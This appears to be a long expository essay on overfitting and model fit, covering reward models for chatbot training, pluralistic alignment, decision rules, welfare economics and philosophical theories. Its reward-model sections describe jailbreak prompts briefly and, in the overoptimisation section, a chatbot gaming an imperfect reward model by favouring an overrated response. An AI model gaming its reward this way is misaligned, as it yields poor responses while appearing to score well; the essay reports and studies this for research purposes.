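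They propose distributional preference learning, in which the model estimates a range of possible scores for each output instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that some hidden context affects the judgments. They tried the method on data from the AI company Anthropic, in which some comparisons were about helpfulness and others about avoiding harm. It detected the conflict between these aims without labels showing which comparisons were about which. It also helped against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to comply with harmful requests, often by setting helpfulness against harmlessness. Marking down responses with a wide range of scores greatly reduced how often the model preferred the jailbroken response. The method gives more detailed scores but doesn't distinguish between people, so a developer could learn that users disagree about the grant information but not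 which users need it.

### Groups of raters, ensembles and personal reward models

One alternative is to fit a separate reward model for each demographic group. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, object that demographic traits explain only part of the variation in judgments, and that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. Narrowly defined groups may also have too little data. For example, splitting 1,000 raters by five age bands, four levels of education and ten regions leaves an average of five raters per group. If 60% of a group's members prefer one response, the share who prefer it among five randomly chosen members has a standard error of 22 percentage points. Asking the same five people about more responses would not make them more representative of the group.

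Halpern and colleagues avoid fixed groups by fitting an ensemble, a small set of reward functions with weights that add up to 1. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for any two responses, the total weight of the functions that score the first one higher equals the share of raters who prefer it. In the Pell Grant comparison, five equally weighted functions would match the 80–20 split exactly if four scored the other content higher and one scored the grant information higher. A single reward function can only predict a share of 0% or 100%, so its squared error on that comparison is at least 0.04. Developers can train a separate chatbot on each function, then show users a range of answers, let them pick the chatbot they like, or choose one at random in proportion to the weights.

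The number of functions needed does not depend on the number of raters. If the ensemble consisted of the true preferences of k randomly drawn raters, its share for any comparison would have a variance of p(1 − p)/k, where p is the true share among all raters. This variance is at most 1/(4k), so an ensemble of 25 functions can have an average squared error of 0.01 or less, which corresponds to an error of about 10 percentage points. However, Halpern and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated ensemble unless P = NP, even for a single prompt with known shares. In practice, they add one reward function at a time and train each on the remaining error. The resulting ensembles had a lower calibration error than the best possible single reward function.

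This approach doesn't require knowing who gave which answer, but without that information it can't separate disagreement from noise. The theory assumes that each rater has a fixed preference between any two responses. If every rater preferred the same response but chose the other by mistake one time in five, a calibrated ensemble would give a fifth of its weight to functions that favour the worse response. Developers could then offer users a version of the chatbot that reflects nobody's preferences. They could detect the problem by asking some raters the same question twice.

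Some functions in an ensemble may represent extreme views, so Halpern and colleagues also show how to remove those that disagree with the population far more than the best single function does. Their guarantee is weak when people really differ. If even the best function disagrees with 20% of judgments, the guarantee allows typical errors of more than 25 percentage points after the removal. Their method identifies outliers only by how often a function disagrees with raters, so it could also remove a function that represents a legitimate minority whose views differ from the majority's on many questions.

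The most fine-grained option is a personal reward model for each user. According to Halpern and colleagues, developers can make this feasible only by retraining a small part of the model for each user or by making strong assumptions about how users differ. One such assumption is that everyone's reward is a different mixture of the same few reward functions. With five shared functions, a user's answers have to determine only a few weights, and partial pooling can pull those weights toward the average when the user has given few answers. But if none of the shared functions represents what a small minority wants, no mixture will predict its members' choices well, however many ratings they give. Halpern and colleagues also worry that accurate personal models could create echo chambers, which is one reason they keep the ensemble small.

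## Reward models with more parameters than data

Taken literally, Akaike's criterion would rule out every large reward model. Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harm contain 321,600 comparisons, according to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026). A reward model with 8 billion parameters trained on them has about 25,000 parameters for each comparison. Fitting a comparison perfectly gains 0.69 units of log-likelihood over a coin toss, so the model can gain at most about 223,000 units, while the criterion's penalty is 8 billion. Yet such models predict well. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 of them, mostly on picking the one good response out of four. The best scored about 77%, compared with 25% for guessing.

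### Fitting scores to comparisons

To build a reward model, developers usually take a trained language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single score. For each comparison, let d be the score of the response the rater chose minus the score of the other. The logistic rule gives the rater's choice a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−d)), so the comparison contributes

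log-likelihood = −ln(1 + exp(−d))

Training changes the parameters in small steps that raise the total over all comparisons. One pass through the data is an epoch.

The raters' choices are noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of responses and repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. At that rate, even a perfect model of a rater would mispredict about one choice in five. Agreement was 74% when the rater had first called one response much better and 59% when the rater had called it slightly better, but with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance.

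Agreement between raters varies with the task. *SocialArena* (2026) had three people give each item one of four labels. All three agreed on 39% of items and exactly two agreed on another 53%, so two randomly chosen raters agreed about 57% of the time. In *TaP* (2025), which used simpler comparisons of two responses, human raters agreed nearly 80% of the time.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling* used software to flag labels that looked wrong. The software flagged 39% of the Anthropic comparisons, 48% of another large set and under 4% of a third. The two high figures probably include labels that weren't mistakes, because if 48% of the labels in a set of two-way comparisons were random errors, the set would contain almost no information. Many flagged labels may reflect close calls or, in Anthropic's case, the conflict between helpfulness and avoiding harm.

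### A single comparison and an unlimited score gap

Suppose a data set contains one comparison of two responses, and repeating the comparison would give the same result 68% of the time, as in the retest. The table shows what happens as training widens the gap between the two responses' scores.

| Score gap, d | Probability given to the chosen response | Log-likelihood, observed choice | Log-likelihood, repeat (average) |
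|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.75 | 0.68 | −0.39 | −0.63 |
| 2 | 0.88 | −0.13 | −0.77 |
| 5 | 0.993 | −0.007 | −1.61 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | −0.00005 | −3.20 |

The fit to the observed choice keeps improving as the reward gap grows, so no finite gap fits best. Prediction, however, is best at a gap of 0.75. At a gap of 10, the model is almost certain of a choice that a repeat would contradict about a third of the time. The fine tea model had the same defect, but only in the rare contexts with ten identical choices. When raters compare each pair only once, every pair is open to this defect because its recorded choices are always unanimous.

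*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows how this can change which response scores highest. In its example, option 1 has a true score of 1, and options 2 and 3 have true scores of 0. Raters compare options 1 and 2 a thousand times, but options 1 and 3 only once. That single comparison favours option 3 with probability 0.27, and when it does, option 3's fitted score rises without limit above option 1's. The other thousand comparisons can't correct the error because they don't involve option 3.

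A real network is partly protected from overfitting because it tends to give similar responses similar scores, so it can learn about one pair from others. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) derives how fast neural reward models approach the true scores as data accumulate, even though raters compare few of the possible pairs. However, Zhu and colleagues found that networks can still overfit when data are finite. Their reward models, which had 125 million to 3 billion parameters, began to predict less well after one or two epochs of training.

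### Restraining the scores

The simplest remedy is to stop training early, which Zhu and colleagues explain with their three options. If all scores start equal, the first training step moves each score in proportion to the option's wins minus its losses. This difference is typically about 461 for option 1 and only 1 for option 3 after its lucky comparison, so option 1 scores higher. But a truly better option would also score lower than option 1 if raters had compared it only once.

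Training for a single epoch became standard practice, but Malik and colleagues found that more than one can help. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses one epoch to train all of an 8-billion-parameter network and two to train only a small set of added parameters. The best number of epochs varies, so developers have to use holdout data to decide when to stop.

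Label smoothing treats each choice as probable instead of certain. With a label of 90% instead of 100%, the best-fitting gap for a pair compared only once is ln 9, or about 2.2. Zhu and colleagues instead move each label part of the way toward the model's current prediction after every epoch. A pair with many comparisons reaches roughly the right gap before its labels change much, while the label of a rarely compared pair moves toward one half before its gap can grow. In their experiments, the error on new comparisons kept falling until training settled. But the only equilibrium in their equations is a gap of zero for every pair, so this method also depends on stopping training in time.

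Developers can also penalise large scores directly. Siththaranjan and colleagues subtract (λ/2) times the sum of squared scores from the log-likelihood, which guarantees a finite solution. With λ = 0.1, a single comparison produces a gap of about 2.1 between the two scores. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) penalise a model when the scores in a training batch don't sum to zero, which restrains extreme values. Their 8-billion-parameter models beat the best earlier ones of that size by more than 5% on difficult comparisons. A chatbot trained with their reward model wrote responses 40% shorter than one trained with an ordinary reward model and had a 7% higher win rate in a standard test, which suggests that the ordinary reward model overvalued length.

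### Coarser and finer ratings

If several people rate each pair, a developer can fit the model to the share of raters who chose each response instead of to a single label. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that the logistic rule can express disagreement only as a smaller gap between the two responses' scores. Their alternative, a form of distributional preference learning, gives each response a mean score and a spread. Comparisons alone can't determine both, because doubling every mean and every spread leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

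Fang and colleagues solve this with two coarse labels per response, one for whether it is at least acceptable and one for whether it is good. Suppose these labels correspond to scores above 0 and above 1, and half the raters call a response good. Its mean score is then 1, and its spread is 1 if 84% call it at least acceptable, or 2 if only 69% do. The method outperformed the plain logistic model on four data sets with frequent disagreement. However, the coarse labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, so they may contain those models' errors.

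Rating several attributes separately can also help. In *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang et al. train on both such ratings and comparisons, and their 7-billion-parameter model outperformed one with 70 billion. Data quality matters too. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to learn superficial cues such as text format, while verified and well-structured data improved results on every benchmark.

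*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* takes a coarser approach, testing models only on pairs where the rater called one response much better. This removes some noise, but it can't show whether a model exaggerates small differences. Malik and colleagues test for this with questions that have several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model does well if the score gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the correct answers. Leading models scored between 61 and 88 out of 100, which means many still gave very different scores to equally good answers.

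### Fitting every label and still predicting well

Large networks can often fit every label, including the wrong ones, and still predict new cases well. *Deep learning* (2021) calls this benign overfitting, where "overfitting" means only that the fit is too close, not that it leads to the usual poor predictions.

Adding parameters to the tea example shows how this is possible. The person took tea 36 times out of 60, and her true probability is 0.6 in every context. The model now has one shared parameter and a private parameter for each occasion, and its prediction for an occasion is the sum of the two. It has 61 parameters for 60 choices, so infinitely many settings fit perfectly. If training selects the setting with the smallest sum of squared parameters, the shared parameter is 36/61, or about 0.59, and each private parameter makes up the difference between that and the actual choice. A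 new occasion has no fitted private parameter, so the model gives tea a 59% chance, close to the true 60%.

The good prediction depends on which of the perfect fits training selects. The model could fit the old choices equally well with the shared parameter set to zero, using only the private ones, but it would then predict coffee on every new occasion. Even with the better setting, the model predicts badly if an old occasion recurs, because it repeats the old choice. Its average squared error there is 0.48, twice that of the coarse model. A reward model that has memorised its labels has the same problem if someone rates an old pair again.

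In a related pattern called double descent, a model's error on new data follows the usual U-shaped curve as its parameter count grows, then falls again once the model can fit every observation. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the same pattern can occur as the number of epochs grows.

### The effective number of parameters

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, explains both patterns by a preference for simple functions. A model that can represent almost any function may still learn a simple one when it fits the data. Wilson demonstrates this with a 15th-order polynomial whose higher-order terms are penalised more heavily. In three simulated problems, the penalised polynomial predicted at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial at every sample size.

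The number of parameters is then a poor guide to flexibility, and Wilson instead uses effective dimensionality:

N_eff = sum of λᵢ/(λᵢ + α)

Each λᵢ measures how sharply the data determine one combination of parameters, and α measures how strongly the penalty restrains it. A combination counts as nearly 1 if the data determine it well and nearly 0 if they barely affect it. In the partially pooled tea model, each term equals the weight on the context's own data, so the six terms add up to the same 1.8 degrees of freedom as before.

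A large network doesn't need an explicit penalty of this kind. According to Wilson, simple solutions take up a growing share of the possible parameter settings as a network gets larger, so training is more likely to find one. Wilson cites experiments in which researchers guessed settings at random until one fitted the data, and the results were competitive with those from ordinary training. The preference for simplicity therefore can't come only from the training procedure.

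*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) disputes this order of explanation. It argues that good solutions take up a large share of the parameter settings because the network favours simple functions, so their share can't be the underlying cause. Researchers also don't agree on how to measure simplicity. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) approximates a network by a polynomial and measures simplicity by the polynomial's effective degree. The degree was a better guide to how well networks predicted than measures of how sensitive the fit is to small changes in the parameters.

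*A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) argues that effective dimensionality can't explain why prediction improves again once a linear regression has more parameters than observations, because it doesn't fall beyond that point. The paper instead calculates an effective number of parameters from how heavily each prediction relies on individual observations, separately for old and new cases. In the tea model with private parameters, this number is 60 for the old occasions, where each prediction copies one choice, and about 1 for new ones.

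The double descent curves from earlier experiments on decision trees, boosting and linear regression became ordinary U-shaped curves when plotted against this count. In the tree experiment, for instance, researchers had enlarged a single tree until it could grow no further, and the second descent began exactly when they started averaging several trees.

The evidence on deep networks, which Curth and colleagues didn't study, is mixed. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) finds that one well-known second descent, on images of handwritten digits, starts exactly where the experimenters changed how they set the network's initial parameters. Other cases of double descent persisted under the paper's complexity measure. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that double descent seldom matters in practice,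 because early stopping and similar regularization normally remove it.

Noisy comparisons remain harmful even if double descent is real. In the experiments Wilson describes, predictions got steadily worse as researchers altered more of the training labels. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) places many practical cases between benign and harmful overfitting, though closer to benign, and describes the general question of when overfitting is harmful as unsolved.

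The theoretical guarantees weaken with noise too. One bound that Wilson uses states that, with probability 1 − δ, the error rate on new data exceeds the rate on old data by at most

√((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

where K is the number of bits needed to describe the fitted model. With 100,000 comparisons, δ = 0.05 and a model that compresses to 10,000 bits, the margin is 19 percentage points. But if a fifth of the labels are random errors, a model that memorises them needs at least 72,000 bits. The margin is then 50 points, which guarantees nothing better than a coin toss.

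### What survives of Forster and Sober's argument

Forster and Sober's central point still holds that a close fit to noisy data overstates how well a model will predict. The formula for the size of the overstatement also holds for new answers to the old questions. The tea model with private parameters has 60 degrees of freedom on its 60 old occasions, so the formula gives an excess error of 2 × 0.24 = 0.48 per choice. This matches the error calculated above because the model's error on the old choices is zero. Curth and colleagues prove that models that fit every observation can't have a second descent when predicting new answers to the old questions.

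Counting adjustable parameters no longer gives a valid k for these models. Akaike's derivation needs a best-fitting hypothesis around which the log-likelihood falls off like a parabola. The tea model with private parameters has infinitely many best-fitting settings, and a flexible reward model fitted to single comparisons has none, because widening the gaps between rewards can always improve the fit. Forster and Sober's procedure of choosing a family and then its best-fitting member therefore doesn't account for how training selects among members that fit almost equally well.

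Forster's reply to DeVito holds up better. If k is strictly a measure of how much estimation adds to the expected error, an effective parameter count can replace the ordinary one, and Curth and colleagues suggest that such counts might make criteria like Akaike's useful again. For now, developers of large networks mostly rely on holdout data. They still have a reason to prefer a simple function when the data are noisy, but no general reason to prefer a small network. The ordinary count remains a reasonable guide for EU and RDEU fitted by maximum likelihood to hundreds of choices.

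### Optimising against an imperfect reward

A chatbot trained on a reward model's scores can learn to give poor responses even when the reward model predicts new comparisons well. This failure, called overoptimisation, is separate from overfitting the comparisons. Zhu and colleagues model training on the scores by making each response's probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(λ × score), where a larger λ means stronger optimisation.

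Suppose a chatbot starts with 100 equally likely responses to a prompt. Fifty are good, and their true value and reward model score are both 1. Another 49 are poor, and their true value and score are both 0. The last response is also poor, but the reward model wrongly gives it a score of 5.

| λ | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 2.63 | 0.41 |
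| 2 | 4.92 | 0.02 |

At first, training moves probability from poor responses to good ones, and the true value rises. With further training, the chatbot gives the overrated response increasingly often, so the score keeps rising while the true value falls sharply. A holdout test would hardly detect the error, because only 2% of randomly chosen pairs include that response.

*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) gives an extreme example. When asked to name a company that gives back to its community, an overoptimised language model produced a long passage repeating that companies should "ensure compliance" and "ensure transparency". The reward model used in training scored it 7.1, while the reference model used as a proxy for true quality scored it −0.9.

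A single wrong label could cause such an error, and more ratings of the same response would then correct it. But overoptimisation can happen without noise. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes how a chatbot's responses gradually stop resembling the ones raters compared, which makes the reward model inaccurate. A modeller who uses gambles for up to £30 to predict choices about £300 has a similar problem, but the new questions don't shift toward the model's errors as a chatbot's responses do.

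Developers can limit how far the chatbot moves from its starting point, which corresponds to keeping λ small. Ackermann and colleagues instead refit the reward model during training, giving more weight to comparisons that resemble the chatbot's current responses. This requires no new ratings, and it significantly outperformed standard methods on summarisation and chatbot tasks. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) considers lowering uncertain scores, but notes that the uncertainty is hard to measure efficiently.

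The members of an ensemble of reward models tend to disagree where data are scarce, so their disagreement is a rough measure of uncertainty. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites a 2024 paper whose title includes the claim that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Models fitted to the same comparisons can share errors, which averaging doesn't remove.

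A high benchmark score is not enough for choosing a reward model either. Malik and colleagues found that training can go significantly worse if the reward model and the chatbot come from different families of language models, even when the reward model scores well on their benchmark.

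## When prediction is not the purpose

A model can predict choices well and still lead to bad decisions, as happens when a reward model is overoptimised. But a prediction error matters to a decision only if it changes the chosen option, so a model that predicts badly can also lead to good decisions. Suppose a café has to start making a regular customer's drink before she orders. She takes tea 55% of the time, and the café makes whichever drink its model gives the higher probability.

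| Model | Probability given to tea | Log-likelihood per new choice (average) | Drink made | How often it is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 0.49 | −0.70 | Coffee | 45% |
| Overconfident | 0.90 | −1.09 | Tea | 55% |

The café does better with the overconfident model, even though that model's probability is off by 35 percentage points and the close model's is off by 6.

The probability at which the café should switch drinks depends on what each mistake costs. If making coffee when she wants tea costs £3, and making tea when she wants coffee costs £1, tea is the better choice whenever its probability is above 25%. For the customer who has tea 80% of the time in three contexts and 40% in the other three, the coarse tea model gives 60% everywhere and misses a large real difference. If the two mistakes cost the same, the café should make coffee in the last three contexts, and relying on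 the coarse model cuts its success rate there from 60% to 40%. If they cost £3 and £1, tea is the better choice in all six contexts, so the café loses nothing by using the coarse model.

Skipping prediction and choosing the rule that would have earned the most on past data also overfits, according to *Model Selection in Utility-Maximizing Binary Prediction* (2019), which proposes a penalty for flexible rules. In its simulations, the penalised rule earned more on new data than common methods did when they assumed the wrong formula for the probabilities. *Ideal Abstractions for Decision-Focused Learning* (2023) merges categories according to how much merging them would harm decisions. Policies based on these categories had lower losses in a wildfire-management task.

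When a model is used to give advice, a person also has to interpret its output. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) proposes dividing an AI system's signal into a few categories, with thresholds set to improve people's decisions. This is meant to work around biases in how people use the signal, so it is not a reason to fit a coarser model.

### Coarse rules as protection against overfitting

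People who make decisions from limited data may prefer coarse rules even when finer ones take no extra effort to use. Al-Najjar and Pai (2014), in *Coarse decision making and overfitting*, model a decision maker who uses classical statistics to draw robust conclusions from data. She avoids rules that respond finely to the available information because she would overfit them. How coarse a rule she chooses depends mainly on how much data she has.

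The measure of simplicity here is the VC dimension, which comes from statistical learning theory. The VC dimension of a family of yes-or-no rules is the largest number of cases for which the family contains a rule for every possible pattern of answers. If the café has to make the same drink in all six contexts, the dimension is 1, because no rule in the family makes tea in one context and coffee in another. If it can choose separately for each context, the dimension is 6. These figures happen to match the parameter counts of the tea models, but *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* points out that some families with a single parameter have an infinite VC dimension. One example is a wave with an adjustable frequency, which can pass above or below each of any number of suitably placed points, in any pattern.

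A simpler case than Al-Najjar and Pai's shows how data and stakes can both matter. Suppose the café earns £1 for each correct guess, and wants to be 95% sure that every rule it considers has a past average close to its long-run average. For M rules and n independent past choices, a standard bound puts the largest gap, as a share of the £1, at

√(ln(40M)/(2n))

There are two rules that make the same drink everywhere, and 2⁶ = 64 that choose separately for each context.

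| Past choices | Earned per correct guess | Largest gap, same drink everywhere | Largest gap, separate choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | £1 | 19p | 26p |
| 600 | £1 | 6p | 8p |
| 600 | £3 | 18p | 24p |

If the café will accept a gap of at most 20p, it must use the coarse rules when it has 60 past choices but can use the fine ones when it has 600. If a correct guess earns £3, the gaps triple, and the café must use the coarse rules even with 600 choices. Al-Najjar and Pai likewise find that a decision maker may choose a coarser rule as the stakes rise.

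Stakes affect the choice of rule in this example only because the tolerance stays at 20p. A café that maximised its expected earnings would keep the same rule, because tripling every payoff does not change the order of the rules. The bound also holds for the worst possible source of data, so a café that relies on it will often choose a coarser rule than it needs.

The effect of sample size also holds outside classical statistics. *Competing Models* (Montiel Olea, Ortoleva and colleagues, 2019) studies Bayesians who compete for an asset that is worth more to whoever predicts better. They all see the same data but use different sets of variables. With small samples, the winner tends to use fewer variables than matter. With large samples, the winner generally uses many, sometimes including irrelevant ones but never leaving out a relevant one.

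A modeller could easily mistake a person's caution about limited data for a taste for simplicity. In *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020), a person compares a fixed payment with an uncertain option whose average payoff she has to estimate from a sample. Options that depend on fewer distinctions are easier to learn about, so sensible rules for handling sampling error favour them. People may also use coarse rules for reasons unrelated to noise. The economist Mandler explains such rules as an efficient way to decide. For example, ten yes-or-no criteria have twenty categories in total and can sort films into 1,024 groups, while two criteria with ten categories each also have twenty but produce only 100 groups.

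### Confidence and stakes

The café could also keep its fine-grained model and rely on less of it when more is at stake. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (Hill, 2018) defends the maxim that the higher the stakes, the more confidence a belief needs before it plays a role in a decision. Suppose a customer took tea 6 times out of 10 in one context and 600 times out of 1,000 in another. The best estimate is 60% in both. A standard Bayesian who assigns that probability to each would bet the same amount on either, but Hill thinks it can be reasonable to treat them differently.

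Hill represents a person's beliefs by a confidence ranking, a nested family of sets of probabilities. The smallest set might contain only 60% for both contexts. The largest might run from 30% to 85% for the context with ten choices and from 56% to 64% for the one with a thousand. A larger set supports fewer statements, but the person holds them with more confidence. A cautiousness coefficient assigns larger sets to decisions with higher stakes. In the version described here, she values a bet using the lowest probability in the assigned set. She would therefore pay up to 60p for a £1 bet on tea in either context. For a £10,000 bet, she would pay up to £3,000 in the ten-choice context and £5,600 in the other.

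A ranking can have two levels or infinitely many, and Hill doesn't specify how many to use when discussing how to apply the approach. Hill does argue that rankings are relatively easy to obtain from experts. An expert only has to say which of two judgements she is more confident in, whereas some rival models require a number for her confidence in each. Hill also describes a convenient form in which every set is a ball around one central probability distribution, so a ranking with infinitely many levels need not have many parameters.

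A model used for decisions rarely needs more levels than there are kinds of stakes. A café that only faces small, medium and large bets will use at most three of the sets. Levels that an expert would order differently if asked again are also not worth recording separately.

### Welfare and the precision fallacy

Economists also use preference models to measure how well off people are by their own standards. This is difficult when people's choices change with context or contradict each other. The most common response in behavioural welfare economics is preference purification. The economist attributes to a person stable preferences that satisfy expected utility theory, treats choices that depart from them as mistakes, and uses those preferences to judge which policies are good for that person.

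Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, argues that the person sometimes has no precise preference, so some of these departures are not errors around one. In one example, someone choosing between three flats cares about size, commute and closeness to nature.

| Flat | Size | Commute | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium distance |

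If she prefers whichever flat is better on more attributes, she prefers D to C, E to D, and C to E. EU rules out this cycle, so it requires her to change at least one preference. But she may never have decided how much extra space would make up for a longer commute, and if she hasn't, nothing in her attitudes determines which preference should change.

Thoma grants, for the sake of argument, that EU is the correct theory of rational choice. It follows that people ought to adopt precise preferences, but not that they ought to adopt one particular set. The precision fallacy is to infer that because someone ought to have precise preferences, an economist can measure her welfare precisely. Someone who gives the popular answers to Allais's questions can become consistent by taking more risk in the first question or less in the second. Thoma hypothesizes that there is often no psychological fact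 about which change better reflects her attitude to risk.

Calling her indifferent doesn't solve the problem. Suppose she can't decide between flat C and flat D, and D's building has flats of every size, the largest of which is clearly better than C. If she were indifferent between C and D, any increase in size that she valued would make the larger flat better than C. But her attitudes may not settle how C compares with flats across a whole range of sizes.

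The harm from false precision is partly practical. A policymaker may push people toward one of two flats when switching between them did them no harm. An economist who has to pick one of several permissible preferences may pick the one that seems wisest. Thoma notes that writers on nudging tend to assume people really prefer the healthier option. Thoma also notes that one method that uses prospect theory to correct risky choices imposes risk neutrality.

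A defender of purification can reply that many inconsistencies are mistakes, such as choosing a flat after misreading the train timetable. Thoma accepts this and applies the argument only to people whose attitudes are vague or unsettled. Choices alone can't show how common such people are. If someone takes flat A 55% of the time, she may have a slight preference for it and choose noisily, or she may have no settled preference. The logistic rule fits both cases and produces a precise difference in utility for each. Thoma's argument therefore shows that a purified preference may not correspond to anything, but not how often that happens.

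The defender can also say that governments have to act, and that there are good reasons to lean toward health or risk neutrality when people's own attitudes don't settle the matter. Thoma agrees that such reasons may exist. But an economist who relies on them is no longer measuring only what people want. Thoma thinks economists should say so and give the public control over any values that economists add.

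The alternative is to leave some options unranked. Thoma cites a 2009 framework by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. It ranks one option above another when a person consistently chooses it, and leaves the pair unranked when her choice varies with context and no clear mistake explains why.

Such an incomplete ranking differs from a coarse model chosen for prediction. A coarse model that uses only size, commute and rent treats two flats that match on all three as equally good, so lowering one rent by £1 makes that flat better. In an incomplete ranking, the two flats can remain unranked even after the rent is lowered. A modeller also chooses a coarse model because data are scarce, and should switch to a finer one as answers accumulate, but more answers will not complete an incomplete ranking if the person herself has not decided how the flats compare.

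The most predictive model can even be finer-grained than the right measure of welfare. In another of Thoma's examples, pictures of nature on an estate agent's walls make a person more likely to choose a flat near the countryside, even though that person thinks the pictures are irrelevant. A forecaster with enough data should include the pictures in the model, but an economist measuring the person's welfare should not give the flat a higher value because of them, and may have to leave it unranked.

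### Theories fitted to intuitions

Philosophers often test theories against people's verdicts on imaginary cases, and these verdicts can be wrong. Williamson (2023), in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, argues that many philosophers have overfitted their theories as a result. Even if each verdict is very likely to be right, a large collection probably contains an error. With 60 independent verdicts that are each 97% reliable, the chance of at least one error is 84%. A philosopher who rejects a theory after a single counterexample will therefore reject some true theories, and one who adds a condition for every counterexample will build the errors into the theory.

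Williamson's main example is the attempt to define knowledge. One traditional account defines it as justified true belief, and in 1963 Edmund Gettier published counterexamples to that account. In a similar counterexample, a person reads the correct time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is justified and true, but most people say she doesn't know the time. Philosophers added conditions to exclude such cases, others found new counterexamples, and the definitions became more complicated without converging.

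The comparison with curve-fitting is imperfect, because Williamson thinks the important errors come from mental shortcuts that everyone shares. Such errors recur, so the comparison faces McIntyre's objection that a penalty for complexity protects against noise but doesn't remove bias. Williamson's case for simplicity is somewhat different. A wrong verdict stands out against a rigid theory but can go unnoticed if the theory is flexible enough to fit every verdict. The philosopher still has to find out whether the verdict or the theory is wrong.

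That is why a verdict may be evidence that a philosopher must not discard. Some have suggested that knowledge is justified true belief and that the verdicts on Gettier's cases are mistaken. Williamson replies that a convincing defence would have to identify the faulty shortcut, give independent evidence that people use it, and show how it produces those verdicts. It would also have to explain why "know" still refers to justified true belief when people don't use it that way. Williamson knows of no promising attempt and also rejects that account on other grounds.

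Adding a parameter to fit awkward cases can also be an advance. Williamson's example is the logic of possibility and necessity, which Saul Kripke transformed between 1959 and 1963 by making the truth of a sentence depend on a "possible world".

Powers extends the worry about overfitting to ethics in *Moral Overfitting*. A moral model takes the facts of a case and predicts whether an act is right or wrong. Kant's principle that one should never treat a person merely as a means doesn't distinguish between men and women, yet Kant also accepted the husband's superiority in marriage. Powers describes this belief as a parameter that makes the model fit the common opinion of the time, but doesn't claim that Kant reasoned this way.

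Holdout tests are of little help here because philosophers have no independent way to observe whether an act was wrong, whereas forecasters can observe the weather. Powers instead proposes restricting the cases to which philosophers fit their models, giving priority to those that a simple rule can generate and that call for the same kind of evaluation. The rule "harm one person to save many" generates both diverting a runaway trolley onto one person and pushing someone off a bridge to stop it. It doesn't obviously generate the philosopher Frances Kamm's version, in which a deadly tractor is also approaching the five people on the track, and the body of the person the trolley hits would stop the tractor. Powers suggests that a model of ordinary cases may not need to fit Kamm's.

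This filter would probably have missed the error in the Kant example, because a simple rule easily generates ordinary marriages. It could also remove the only case that reveals an important distinction, and Powers admits that some strange cases may matter a great deal. Whether to keep them depends on the purpose. Powers accepts that an exceptionless moral law must give the right answer about the tractor too. Allais's questions are also strange cases, since few people choose between millions for certain and a gamble for more. A modeller who only wants to forecast everyday purchases might reasonably leave out the answers, but one who wants to know whether people follow EU can't dismiss a pattern that 17 of 29 subjects showed.
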